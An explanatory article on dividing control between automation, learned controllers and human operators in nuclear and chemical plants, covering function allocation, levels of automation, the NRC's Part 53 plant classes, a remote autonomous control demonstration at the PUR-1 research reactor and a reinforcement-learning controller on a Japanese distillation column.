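# How control should pass between automation and human operators in safety-critical plants

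## Operators, automation and the ways they share control of a plant

People and automatic systems jointly control nuclear power stations, chemical works, refineries and similar plants. Automatic equipment holds temperatures, pressures and flows near their targets, carries out long sequences of pump and valve operations, and shuts the plant down if a measurement crosses a safety limit. A control-room crew monitors all this, changes the targets, deals with faults and operates equipment by hand when necessary. Engineers and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to divide the work. The argument matters more now that designers of new reactors plan to automate heavily and machine-learning programs can choose settings that engineers or operators once chose.

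### The layers of control

In one example from a chemical works, two liquids flow into a stirred tank and react at about 150 °C. Steam in a jacket around the tank warms the mixture until the reaction starts. The reaction then gives off heat, and cooling water replaces the steam. If the tank gets too cold, the liquids stop reacting and build up. If it gets too hot, the reaction speeds up and releases more heat, which speeds it up further, and in the worst case the tank bursts.

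The lowest layer is the control loop. A sensor measures the temperature, and a small controller compares the reading with a target (the "setpoint") and opens or closes the cooling valve to shrink the difference. The loop repeats every second or so while the plant runs. Similar loops control the pressure and the flow of each liquid.

Supervisory software sits above the loops and sets their targets. During start-up, it might raise the temperature target in steps over two hours. In normal running, it might calculate the feed rate that gives the most product for the energy used. An AI controller, a learned program that chooses plant settings or control actions, can replace the supervisory software, or it can replace the loops and move the valves directly. The control-room crew oversees both layers. Operators can change a target, stop the feed, or switch a loop to manual and position the valve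 themselves.

The protection system is separate from the rest, with its own sensors, logic and valves. Its only job is to close the feeds and open an emergency cooling line when the temperature reaches a set limit, say 180 °C, whatever the loops, the software or the crew are doing.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), the work of experts from eight countries, classifies plant automation by how far an operator can influence it. It starts with displays and ordinary controls, followed by computer aids that summarise or diagnose, and then loops and sequences that operators can usually switch to manual. It ends with automatic trips, which shut equipment down, and interlocks, which block unsafe actions; operators typically have little scope to intervene in either. The experts found that fully automatic equipment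 guards the safety limits in almost all cases, but that countries differ in whether operators may adjust those limits, veto an automatic action or add to it by hand. Some plants also fit limitation systems, which act early to avoid the need for a trip. In the vessel, such a system would halve the feed at 170 °C.

How much control an automated system has does not depend on its complexity. A diagnostic aid may be the most elaborate program on the site and still be unable to move a valve, while the trip may simply compare two numbers and be impossible for anyone in the control room to override.

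### When control changes hands

A control transfer moves authority to act on the plant between automation and a human operator. It is a takeover when the operator receives control and a handback when the operator returns control to automation.

Many transfers are planned. At start-up, the crew may fill and warm the vessel manually, then return the temperature loop to automation once the reading is steady. Other transfers begin when the automation prompts the operator to take over, for example because two temperature sensors disagree or the feed has a composition that was not in the AI controller's training data. Failures can also force a transfer. When a sensor breaks, the loop may drop to manual, leaving the cooling valve where it was. The operator has to notice this before responding, which is why the IAEA experts wanted the displays to draw attention unmistakably to any function that trips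 to manual. Operators also sometimes step in unprompted because they have seen or heard something that no sensor measures.

A transfer of control seldom covers the whole plant. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff review of how designers divide work between people and machines, gives the example of a ruptured tube in a steam generator. A steam generator is a heat exchanger in which hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. Within a few minutes of the rupture, automation, the operator and natural physical processes each handle part of the response. The protection system will probably shut the reactor down automatically, but if it fails to, the operator does so. The operator then follows a procedure to isolate the damaged generator, closing its steam valve and sending feedwater to the others.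 Meanwhile, hot water rises and cooler water sinks, and this natural circulation carries heat away from the fuel without a command from anyone.

The operator's role as backup in that example is awkward. One of the IAEA experts' design principles is that tasks given to automation should, if possible, not return to people when the automation fails. They reason that designers usually automate a task because it is beyond what a person can do, and it is still beyond a person when the automation fails. Operators also lose skills they don't use. But the experts acknowledge that plants often expect people to take over. They ask designers to make automation reliable enough that people rarely need to, and to make it fail gradually when it does fail.

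### Function allocation

Function allocation is the design step that assigns each plant function to people, automation, passive features (which rely on effects such as gravity or natural circulation) or a mixture of these. Its best-known tool, now called the Fitts list, is an eleven-entry comparison of people with the machines of the time. It comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), which was written to plan research on air traffic control.

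| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing much information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
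| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

If the list is applied literally, a machine controls the vessel's temperature loop and the crew works out why a batch is behaving strangely. Plants do divide the work roughly this way.

Critics have attacked the Fitts list almost from the start. de Winter and Dodou (2011) collect the objections in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. By 1962, Fitts himself thought his effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Jordan argued in 1963 that people and machines complement each other, and that describing people in machine terms leads designers to remove the people. Dekker and Woods argued in 2002 that people and computers have no fixed strengths to list, because giving a task to a computer changes the work that remains and creates new human weaknesses.

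De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a scientific theory that explains the allocations designers actually make, with machines getting the jobs they do better than people. The theory holds up well as a description, but defending the list this way concedes much of the critics' case, because an engineer deciding whether to automate the vessel's start-up needs a method for choosing, not a theory of what engineers tend to do. The left-hand column, which lists what people do better, has also become less accurate. De Winter and Dodou grant that machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning, and the NRC staff review notes that automation now rivals or exceeds people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human.

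In the IAEA document's method, designers first sort functions into those they must automate, those better automated, those that belong with people and those to share. They then check the jobs that result, revise the assignments and check again. Closing the vessel's feeds within a second of a dangerous reading must be automatic, because no person is fast or consistent enough. Logging temperatures all night is better automated, because it is dull. Dealing with a combination of faults that no designer foresaw goes to people. The IAEA experts regard an operator strictly following a written procedure as a kind of automation, which they call "hard manual" control. They would automate it where they could and keep people for planning and diagnosis. They also warn that designers may leave a function to the operator only because they cannot specify it precisely enough to automate.

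The NRC still judges designs against guidance whose technical basis dates from the early 1980s. For the NRC staff review, published on 31 December 2025, the staff searched the literature to find out whether something better had appeared. They tested 67 keywords, kept 64 and searched three databases for each, which gave 8,729 records after they removed duplicates. Screening by title left 2,088, and screening by abstract, with two people judging each one independently, left 638. The final set held 123 sources, including some that the staff found in the reference lists of other papers. The search is weaker than these numbers suggest because the staff set aside the results of any keyword that returned more than 1,000 hits, and they give function allocation and levels of automation as examples. The most obvious search terms may therefore have contributed little except through the reference lists.

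Many of the methods are qualitative, meaning that they describe possible divisions of work in words and rely on expert discussion to choose among them. Quantitative methods measure or simulate things like workload, errors and completion times. Dickerson's NRC slides on the same review, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About Advanced Forms*, list 39% of the sources as qualitative, 27% as mixed and 24% as quantitative, with the remaining 10% outside the classification. About two-thirds of the sources are therefore at least partly qualitative. The staff found no meaningful relation between a method's type and its year of publication.

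The staff also found a gap in older methods, which treat people, active equipment and passive features as separate categories, even though a new reactor may depend on all of them for a single safety function. They suggest starting from the full set of actions a plant needs, without assuming who or what performs each one.

### Levels and stages of automation

A plant can be automated to different degrees, and most of this literature uses a scale to distinguish them. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced the scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The scale has ten levels, given here in the form that later authors made standard. Suppose that the vessel's temperature is rising slowly and that reducing the feed would lower it.

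| Level | What the automation does | In the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the operator decides and acts | The operator spots the rise and cuts the feed |
| 2 | Offers all the options | A screen lists every possible response |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen lists two |
| 4 | Recommends one | The screen recommends 10% less feed |
| 5 | Acts if the operator approves | The feed falls once the operator accepts |
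| 6 | Acts unless the operator vetoes in time | The feed falls after a minute unless the operator objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The feed falls and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | The operator has to call up the explanation |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own rules call for it | A message may or may not appear |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | The feed falls, with no message and no override |

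Level 5 is operation by consent and level 6 is operation by exception. Both matter a good deal when control has to pass between automation and operators.

The scale mixes up how much authority the operator keeps with how much the operator is told. For example, the operator cannot veto the vessel's protection system, which suggests level 10, but the system also sets off an alarm that nobody could miss, which suggests level 7.

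A single number also does not show which part of a job the machine performs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting), each with its own level of automation. In the vessel, sensors gather the readings. Software analyses them and predicts that the temperature will reach 165 °C in ten minutes. A person or a machine decides to cut the feed, and a valve motor carries out the decision.

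Two versions of the vessel show why the stages matter. In one, software analyses the trend and recommends a feed rate, and the operator turns the valve. In the other, the operator studies the trend and chooses the rate, and a program carries out the change. Both are loosely half-automated, but if the software fails, the first operator has to diagnose the trend without help, while the second has to change the feed rate by hand. Parasuraman and colleagues built the model on the premise that automation changes people's work and doesn't simply reduce it. Dekker and Woods made a similar point in criticising the Fitts list.

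Of the 123 sources in the NRC staff review, 112 discuss levels of automation. The literature overwhelmingly favours a moderate degree, around levels 5 and 6, where machines detect and identify problems and people make the decisions. The staff explain that machines cannot yet exercise judgement and expertise. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because much of it predates current AI (the search covered publications from 1983 to 2024, according to Dickerson) and because authors who share a framework tend to reach similar recommendations.

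In a reply to comments by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of levels and stages of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match what happens in real settings. The levels and stages are still convenient for describing what a design does, but they are a poor basis for predicting how a crew will cope with it.

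### Two meanings of "supervise", and four views

The word "supervise" causes more confusion than any other in this subject. In human supervision, automation acts and a person monitors it and intervenes when needed: the AI controller runs the vessel while an operator watches the trends. Checking automation reverses the roles. The operator acts, and a machine watches those actions and warns, asks for confirmation or blocks them, as when an interlock refuses to open the feed valve because the stirrer has stopped. ("Supervisory software", the layer that sets targets for the loops, is an engineering name and implies neither arrangement.)

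As early as 1951, Fitts and colleagues preferred having machines monitor people to having people monitor machines. They urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over after a breakdown, and they asked engineers to consider seriously using machines to monitor people and prevent dangerous mistakes. They were psychologists writing about air traffic control, and they had no plant data to support this judgement. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected readers to dispute the claim that people make extremely poor monitors, and thought research could settle the matter.

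The 1951 report also outlined possible roles for the human operator, from no role, through monitoring, to full control with machine assistance. Present-day positions on plant control cover a similar range, but also include the idea that the division of work between operators and automation can change.

- Safety functions should not depend on an operator at all, because automatic protection and passive features can perform them faster and more reliably than a person under stress.
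- Automation, including AI controllers, should run the plant, with people supervising it and stepping in when it reaches its limits.
- Operators should stay in control of the plant, with automation advising them and checking what they do.
- The division of work should shift during operation, giving more to automation or more to people as workload and plant conditions change.

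## The case for removing the operator from safety functions

In an emergency takeover, the operator has to notice the problem, work out its cause, choose a response and carry it out, all before damage begins. If each of these four steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, the takeover succeeds only about 81% of the time. Better displays and more training can raise that figure, but a designer can also remove the risk of a failed takeover by arranging the plant so that nobody has to act to keep it safe.

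People can also intervene wrongly, for instance by shutting off cooling that the plant needs. Advocates therefore want safety equipment that works without operators and that operators cannot disable by mistake. Their argument covers only safety functions, which in a reactor are controlling the chain reaction, removing heat and containing radioactive material, and does not address who should run the plant the rest of the time.

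### Inherent, passive and automatic safety

*Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Human-System Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (2021), which NRC staff wrote to prepare a new licensing rule, describes four ways to keep a reactor safe. From least to most dependent on people, they are inherent characteristics, passive features, automatic systems and manual action.

An inherent safety characteristic removes a hazard through the choice of materials and the basic design. One example is a negative temperature coefficient in a reactor core, where neutrons split uranium nuclei, releasing heat and more neutrons. Reactivity is positive when this chain reaction is growing, zero when it is steady and negative when it is dying away. A negative coefficient means that reactivity falls as the core heats up, partly because hotter uranium captures more neutrons without splitting. Suppose a control rod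 slips out and adds 0.001 of reactivity, while each degree of warming subtracts 0.00002. Once the core is 50 °C hotter (0.001 divided by 0.00002), the two effects cancel and the chain reaction stops growing. This requires no sensor, motor or person, but the fuel has to tolerate the extra 50 °C.

The stirred tank described earlier has the opposite feedback, since its reaction speeds up as it gets hotter. A designer could still make it inherently safer by diluting the liquids. If the mixture were so dilute that a complete reaction warmed it by only 20 °C, the tank would heat up from 150 °C to at most 170 °C, below its 180 °C limit.

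Passive features need no outside power. Reactors need them, or a similar means of cooling, because the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at about 6% of full power immediately after shutdown and about 1% a few hours later. Natural circulation can carry this heat away if the heat exchanger sits above the core. The driving pressure equals the density difference between the cool and hot water, multiplied by gravitational acceleration and the height of the loop. With a difference of 50 kg per cubic metre and a height of 10 metres, the pressure is about 5,000 pascals, or a twentieth of atmospheric pressure. That is enough to move water through wide, clear pipes, but a closed valve would stop the flow. If the heat goes into a tank of water that boils away, somebody eventually has to refill the tank.

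An automatic shutdown is an active system because it depends on sensors and logic working. In a reactor, they trigger the protection system to cut the current holding up the control rods, which then fall by gravity into the core and absorb neutrons. Other automatic systems, such as emergency cooling pumps, need power for as long as they run. The NRC staff note that automatic systems reduce the scope for human error without eliminating it, and that they are vulnerable to design flaws.

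The same staff describe inherent characteristics as "absolutely reliable", but a footnote quotes a qualification from Sandia National Laboratories. It is hard to imagine an outside disturbance that would defeat reactivity feedback, but several could defeat passive cooling unless the reactor's power is so low that its leftover heat can always escape to the air. The staff regard limiting the size of the hazard as the most reliable protection, because it still helps when equipment, maintenance or the design itself is at fault. Very small reactors therefore have the best claim to need no operator for safety.

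### Two classes of plant in US law

The older US rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever a power reactor is running. In March 2026 the NRC issued 10 CFR Part 53, an optional licensing route for a wider range of reactors, which took effect on 29 April according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. Every plant under Part 53 is either a self-reliant-mitigation facility or an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility. The US government's online regulations (eCFR, 2026) define both terms in *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*. Two NRC psychologists, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), explain in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear* that the names reflect whether the plant can deal with an accident by itself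 or may need its operators to act.

The NRC decides the class when it approves the plant's operating licence. A self-reliant design must meet all five criteria in section 53.800, the eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026). A "credited" action is one that the safety analysis relies on.

1. The plant meets the rule's safety criteria, including its radiation dose limits, without credited human action to mitigate an event.
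2. The risk assessment shows acceptable results for the analysed events without relying on human action.
3. The function allocation shows that no safety function relies on credited human action.
4. The plant responds to those events using only features that credible human errors cannot disable, and that do not credibly need manual operation when equipment fails.
5. Defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection, needs no important human action.

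The fourth criterion goes furthest because it covers human error as well as the absence of human help. It includes errors of omission, such as failing to reopen a valve, and errors of commission, such as switching off the wrong pump. Designers can meet it with inherent characteristics or with engineered protections against human failures. One commenter asked for "digital software/controls" to be added to that list, but the NRC (2026) refused in its response to comments because the criterion is meant to secure "highly robust mechanisms" against human error. In the same document, the NRC accepts that an applicant may use automation to meet the criteria. Software can therefore help a plant qualify, but the applicant must show that people cannot credibly defeat it, which is harder for a program that people configure and update than for a property of the fuel.

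In the 2024 draft, the fifth criterion was adequate defence in depth without reliance on human action. A commenter objected that this seemed to exclude people from every layer. Under the final wording, operators can contribute to defence in depth as long as the plant doesn't need an important action from them. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the US industry's trade association, describes the new wording as an improvement in its slides.

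The institute proposed that a plant should qualify if it needed no operator for a fixed period, suggesting 72 hours in one place and seven days in another. It warned that few plants would meet a criterion with no time limit. The NRC rejected the proposal, replying that an arbitrary period would not show that the plant had reached a defined end state without human help. The NRC's criterion is much stricter than the common convention that operators need not act in the first 30 minutes, but the NRC expects many designers to meet it.

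As the NRC explains it, a plant's class depends on whether safe operation relies on the operator, not on how much of the plant is automated. A reactor that software runs all year is interaction-dependent if someone has to open a valve after an accident. A reactor can be self-reliant even if its crew adjusts the power by hand every morning.

### What changes for the people who stay

How the NRC treats operators depends on the plant's class. At a self-reliant plant, operators hold a general licence. The eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* (2026) grants this licence directly to people employed to handle the controls, if they meet its conditions. The other differences come from the NRC's response to comments, the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* (2026) and the staffing rules in the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining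 the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026).

| | Interaction-dependent plant | Self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Individual, expiring after six years | General, with no application or renewal |
| Examinations | NRC approves the examinations; full retest at least every 24 months | NRC approves the programme, not each examination; the plant proposes how often to retest |
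| Medical requirements | Yes | None specific to operators; drug and alcohol rules apply |
| Staffing plan | Numbers, positions and qualifications, supported by human-factors analysis | Enough operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually, with someone always responsible |

A New York State agency objected to the lighter treatment and wanted medical standards like those for other nuclear operators. The NRC answered that the operators given the lighter treatment have no role in fulfilling safety functions. For the proposed rule, it had estimated savings of about $2 million per facility.

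The regulator's human-factors review, which checks whether people can do what the design requires of them, also shrinks. NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) directs reviewers towards the human actions that matter most to safety and are hardest to perform reliably. The NRC expects a self-reliant design to need little additional review, but the applicant must still submit a function allocation as part of the proof that the plant belongs in the class.

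Operators still have many duties even with no credited human action. Those in both classes must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they work, even if that is off site. At a self-reliant plant they must also be qualified to judge whether equipment is fit for service, control maintenance and plant configuration, direct other staff, carry out the emergency plan and notify the authorities, according to CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* (2026), a copy of section 53.805.

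Some of these powers apply to events that no written procedure covers. Under the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), a plant may depart from its licence in an emergency if it must act immediately to protect the public and no adequate action within the licence is apparent. At a self-reliant plant, a generally licensed operator can approve the departure. Both classes of plant must also have an engineer available to help the shift with situations outside its procedures and training.

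For routine control, Part 53 allows more automation than the older rules, which do not let a grid control centre change a reactor's output directly. Part 53 permits this, which it calls load following, if a protection system, an automated control system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse an unsafe demand, so the refusal need not come from a person.

### Proposals for reactors that run themselves

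Some developers want to go further. Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies* surveys public information on designs ranging from highly automated to fully autonomous, so that the NRC can see where its review guidance may need to change. In *Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*, the laboratory's Agarwal (2025) describes microreactors, the smallest designs, as transportable units for remote communities with "little to no on-site staff". The Nuclear Energy Institute wrote in 2019 that some microreactors might need operators only to start the reactor for the first time or to load and unload fuel.

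Part 53 still requires licensed operators to continually monitor even a self-reliant plant. One commenter proposed letting an unlicensed person select a "state" or "mode" for the reactor and leave the rest to automation. The NRC replied that this might be acceptable if the person did not handle anything that directly changes the reactor's power, and if a licensed operator monitored the plant during any action that might affect it.

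Part 57, a separate proposed rule for microreactors and similar low-consequence designs, would loosen this further. The NRC's outline would let applicants include features for off-site or autonomous operation, and Power Magazine reported that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet. An operator watching twenty reactors can't be expected to intervene quickly at one of them, so the fleet model depends on the reactors being able to keep themselves safe.

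### Closed valves and unforeseen events

The most practical objection is that people can disable a passive system long before an emergency. A technician might close a valve to work on a cooling loop and forget to reopen it, so that no water flows when the loop is needed months later. Closed valves blocked the emergency feedwater at Three Mile Island in 1979 in much the same way. The NRC staff acknowledge that incorrect alignment and gradual deterioration can disable passive features, so a plant that needs no operator takeover may still need years of careful maintenance.

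Advocates can reply that a closed valve would hamper a human response too, and that the fourth criterion deals with this error. A designer can leave the valve out, lock it open or choose one that opens when power fails. The staffing rules also require automatic indication when a safety system is bypassed, and the owner must keep the plant within the self-reliant criteria throughout its operating life. These are good answers for errors the analysts thought of, but the criterion covers only "credible" errors, and someone has to decide which errors are credible.

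The objection about unforeseen events is harder to answer. All five criteria depend on analysis, and one commenter on the draft pointed out that risk assessments have limited capabilities and do not cover every scenario. The NRC replied that it would judge each design's defence in depth individually, which is reasonable but does not make the list of scenarios complete. The exemption from medical requirements depends on the same analysis, so it could cover an operator who would have a large safety role in an event that nobody analysed.

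The advocates' best reply is that some physical safeguards work even if the designers did not foresee the cause of an accident. A negative temperature coefficient reduces reactivity as the reactor heats up, whatever the cause. A small stock of radioactive material limits the harm even when the analysis is wrong. An operator, moreover, might not understand a situation that the designers had not foreseen. This argument is strong for controlling the chain reaction and for very small reactors. It is weaker for passive cooling, which needs an open path and somewhere for the heat to go. It is weaker still for software, which responds only to conditions that its sensors can detect and its program can handle.

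Morrow and Hughes Green distinguish autonomous designs that rely on operators to step in under unanticipated conditions from those that give operators only a basic shutdown control. The first brings back the takeover problem, since the operator has to understand a system that normally needs no help. The second avoids most of that problem, but operators cannot restore lost cooling with only a shutdown control.

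Operating experience with autonomous reactors is limited. The NRC staff asked the US Department of Energy and foreign counterparts, and found no autonomous power reactor to study. The closest example was SLOWPOKE-2, a small research reactor at the Royal Military College of Canada, which Canada licenses to run unattended in automatic mode. It produces about 20 kilowatts of heat, while a microreactor generating 20 megawatts of electricity would produce well over a thousand times as much. SLOWPOKE-2 therefore shows that a regulator will accept an unattended reactor, but it is little guide to staffing a commercial one. Engineers can measure temperature feedback and natural circulation in tests, as advocates can point out, without waiting decades for an operating record. But these tests only establish how the core and coolant behave, not how often a small crew, or a contractor visiting twice a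 year, will leave something in the wrong position.

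## The case for automation that runs the plant under human supervision

A reactor that can keep itself safe still has to start up, change power and shut down, and a chemical works has to keep its product within specification day and night. According to the second of the four views, automation should do this routine work under human supervision. In the stirred tank, the crew would decide how much product to make, and the AI controller would warm the mixture and choose the feed rate.

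### Why supporters want automation in control

Cost is a large part of the argument, especially for small reactors. A reactor that produces a twentieth of a large plant's electricity does not earn enough to cover the wages of a crew of the same size. Cetiner and Ramuhalli (2019), in *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies*, planned the controls for a small experimental reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with staffing costs in mind. They chose start-up and shutdown as the first operations to automate because both follow detailed procedures and take a lot of labour and time. They also thought automation could improve safety by responding faster to abnormal conditions, but warned that badly developed automation could add risk.

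Their design has three layers and a separate protection system, which uses components that regulators already accept wherever possible. Ordinary control loops form the bottom layer. The middle layer is a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed list of modes and changes mode only when stated conditions hold. It might move from "heating" to "low power" only after temperature and pressure have both reached their targets. The top layer is for more complex decisions, but the designers had not settled how it would work. They preferred the finite state machine partly because engineers can test it thoroughly. A learned controller has no list of modes to check, so designers tend to constrain it with fixed limits.

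Cetiner and Ramuhalli expected regulators to accept autonomous microreactors only if the designs relied heavily on passive safety and held little radioactive material. Human supervision is therefore easiest to defend in plants where little harm would result if the operator failed to take over, and those plants also have the best case for not needing an operator to keep them safe.

The savings grow if one crew can look after several reactors. A policy statement by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) describes the goal of operating many reactors across a region from a single control centre. Stylianos Chatzidakis, a nuclear engineer at Purdue University in Indiana, suggests in an article from the university that staff hundreds or thousands of miles away could monitor several reactors at once, and that experiments could measure how much this would save.

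Suppose one operator oversees twenty reactors, and each needs an hour of attention once a year, at random and independently of the others. While the operator deals with one reactor, the chance that another will need help within the hour is about 19 in 8,760, or 0.2%. But a storm or a grid failure could affect all twenty reactors at once, and one operator could not deal with them all.

Supporters also expect steadier control and lighter workloads. A program can make small corrections to several valves at any hour without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people, which should leave the crew more attention for problems the program cannot handle. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese supplier of plant control systems, defines its "autonomous control AI" as able to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", so people still have to deal with the rest.

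### Remote power control at PUR-1

PUR-1 is a low-power reactor that Purdue uses mainly for teaching and experiments. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reports that engineers in Idaho Falls held its power steady without anyone on site moving a control rod by hand. The system linked computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. The team began with an ordinary control loop, then added a reinforcement-learning model, a program that learns by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. The model ran inside software that simulates the reactor's physics.

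*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes how the automation moved a single auxiliary rod, guided by a digital twin, a computer model that live measurements keep in step with the reactor. The rod holds indium foils in a sealed plastic container, and a motor moves it to make small changes in reactivity. The reactor's three ordinary control rods belong to a separate control system, which sends its readings to the twin through a data diode, a link that carries data in one direction only. Commands from the twin go only to the auxiliary rod's own controller, so a faulty command can disturb the reactor slightly but cannot move the ordinary control rods.

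Theos and colleagues tried several ways of controlling the auxiliary rod. The simplest reacts to the difference between measured and target power. A predictive controller calculates how the reactor would respond to different rod movements, then selects the best sequence that stays within limits on power, its rate of change and added reactivity.

The reactivity limit keeps the chain reaction slow enough to control. In PUR-1, about 0.75% of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products, and this delay slows the reaction's growth. If the added reactivity exceeded about 0.0075, the reaction could grow without the late neutrons. Each generation would then last no more than about a ten-thousandth of a second, far too short for an operator or a motor-driven rod to respond.

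According to Idaho National Laboratory, the reactor's safety systems could override the automation throughout. Staff on site could also intervene, because the automation never controlled the main rods. The Purdue team had earlier calibrated the auxiliary rod by moving it in small steps while an operator compensated for each change. An operator who disliked what the automation was doing could compensate in the same way or shut the reactor down. Both are easier than fully taking over controls that a machine has been handling.

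Slides by Chatzidakis (2026) describe a related Purdue project in which software chooses among possible actions. One model identifies what the reactor is doing, such as starting up or holding constant power. Fixed rules limit the available actions, and another model forecasts the result of each. The software then scores the forecasts and picks the best action that would not break a safety constraint.

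That safeguard depends on accurate forecasts. When Theos and colleagues ran their digital twin through a full operating cycle, its power estimates differed from the measured values by 9.2% on average. With errors of that size, a limit on predicted power would need a wide margin.

The demonstration showed that remote automation can adjust the power of a real reactor, but it was not a demanding test of human supervision. The automation had to smooth out small fluctuations during steady operation, and the laboratory's announcement doesn't say how long it ran or how closely it held the target. PUR-1 is also a forgiving reactor; in an earlier experiment, five hours of operation warmed the water near the top of the pool by only about 1 °C.

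### A learned controller on a distillation column

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has a much longer record. Yokogawa first tested an AI controller there in early 2022, when JSR Corporation owned the plant. ENEOS Materials owns it now. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by distillation, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The liquid level in the distillation column has to stay steady to protect product quality, and heating the column with waste heat instead of fresh steam saves energy.

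Changes in the weather upset this balance, and the existing automation could not compensate, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, takes this account from a talk that Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, gave at a Yokogawa conference.

Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it by reinforcement learning. The Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm with Yokogawa. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute, regards the design of the reward function, the formula that scores each result, as the key step. A poor formula might reward the controller for saving steam even as the liquid level drifted. Engineers compared the controller's behaviour with plant data and their own knowledge of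 the process. If they struggled to explain that behaviour, or could not see a clear energy saving, they returned the controller to training.

For the next six months, the AI proposed valve settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the team let it move the valves directly, within rule-based limits and with the plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems still active. It ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and the companies announced formal adoption in March 2023. According to Sakura's 2026 account, the controller had been in use for more than four years.

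Yokogawa reports that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control and stayed stable while outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that the AI keeps the level within 5% of its target and, unlike a person, can move both valves at once. They hope to narrow the range to about 2%.

All these figures come from the companies involved. The steam comparison is with manual control of a task that conventional automation had failed to handle, so it does not show that a learned controller would beat a good conventional one. Sakura himself advises leaving conventional controllers that already work well in place.

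The companies' accounts also differ on how well the AI handles changes to the plant. One benefit listed in the 2023 announcement is that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. The later case study describes a new, more stable version that began operating in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown. Unless the two accounts refer to different shutdowns, the evidence that the original model could handle a modified plant is weak.

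Operators can stop the AI at any time and return to the plant's ordinary control system, but that system never managed these two valves by itself, so operators would have to adjust them manually again. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators missed 3,360 rounds of practice during the 35-day test alone, and they have missed far more over four years of automatic control. Experienced staff are also retiring, which Masataka Masutani of ENEOS Materials calls a severe challenge for the industry.

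This loss of practice is probably acceptable. The column changes slowly enough for operators to control it with adjustments every 15 minutes, and a clumsy takeover would mostly waste steam or spoil some product. The separate safety equipment is meant to handle anything worse.

The operators were also unsure when they were allowed to step in. During the 35-day test, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask if they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff say operators are now comfortable with it. Asking permission did no harm in this slow process, but the delay could do harm in a faster one.

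Yokogawa has since applied the technology on a larger scale at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In October, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI controllers were running the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas with a liquid called amine. Early results showed 10–15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use and a "significant decrease" in manual intervention, although a detailed evaluation was still under way. ENEOS Materials wants to try the AI on the next stage of its own process, polymerisation, which its staff expect to be difficult.

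### What supervision demands of operators

Reactor operators have traditionally built their skill by handling controls and noticing cues such as vibration and sound. Morrow and Hughes Green expect operators of advanced reactors to do little by hand and to spend their time monitoring, diagnosing and managing exceptions. These operators will depend entirely on their displays, so they may not notice a fault that the sensors miss or that is hard to find among the details on a screen.

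The two NRC psychologists also expect digital control rooms to bring new kinds of error. An operator might think the automation is in one mode when it is in another, act on the wrong reactor, or miss a cue on a crowded screen. Operators miss faults when they trust the automation too much and intervene needlessly when they trust it too little. When a team works from several places, unclear authority can cause hesitation or conflicting actions. The phone calls at Yokkaichi were a mild example of this hesitation, even though everyone worked for the same plant.

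Some of the difficulties are organisational. Morrow and Hughes Green note that new companies may run advanced reactors, sometimes as fleets spread over many sites, and that a reactor's developer may train the operators instead of their employer doing so. Small crews and shared responsibilities can then make it harder for the organisation to retain knowledge.

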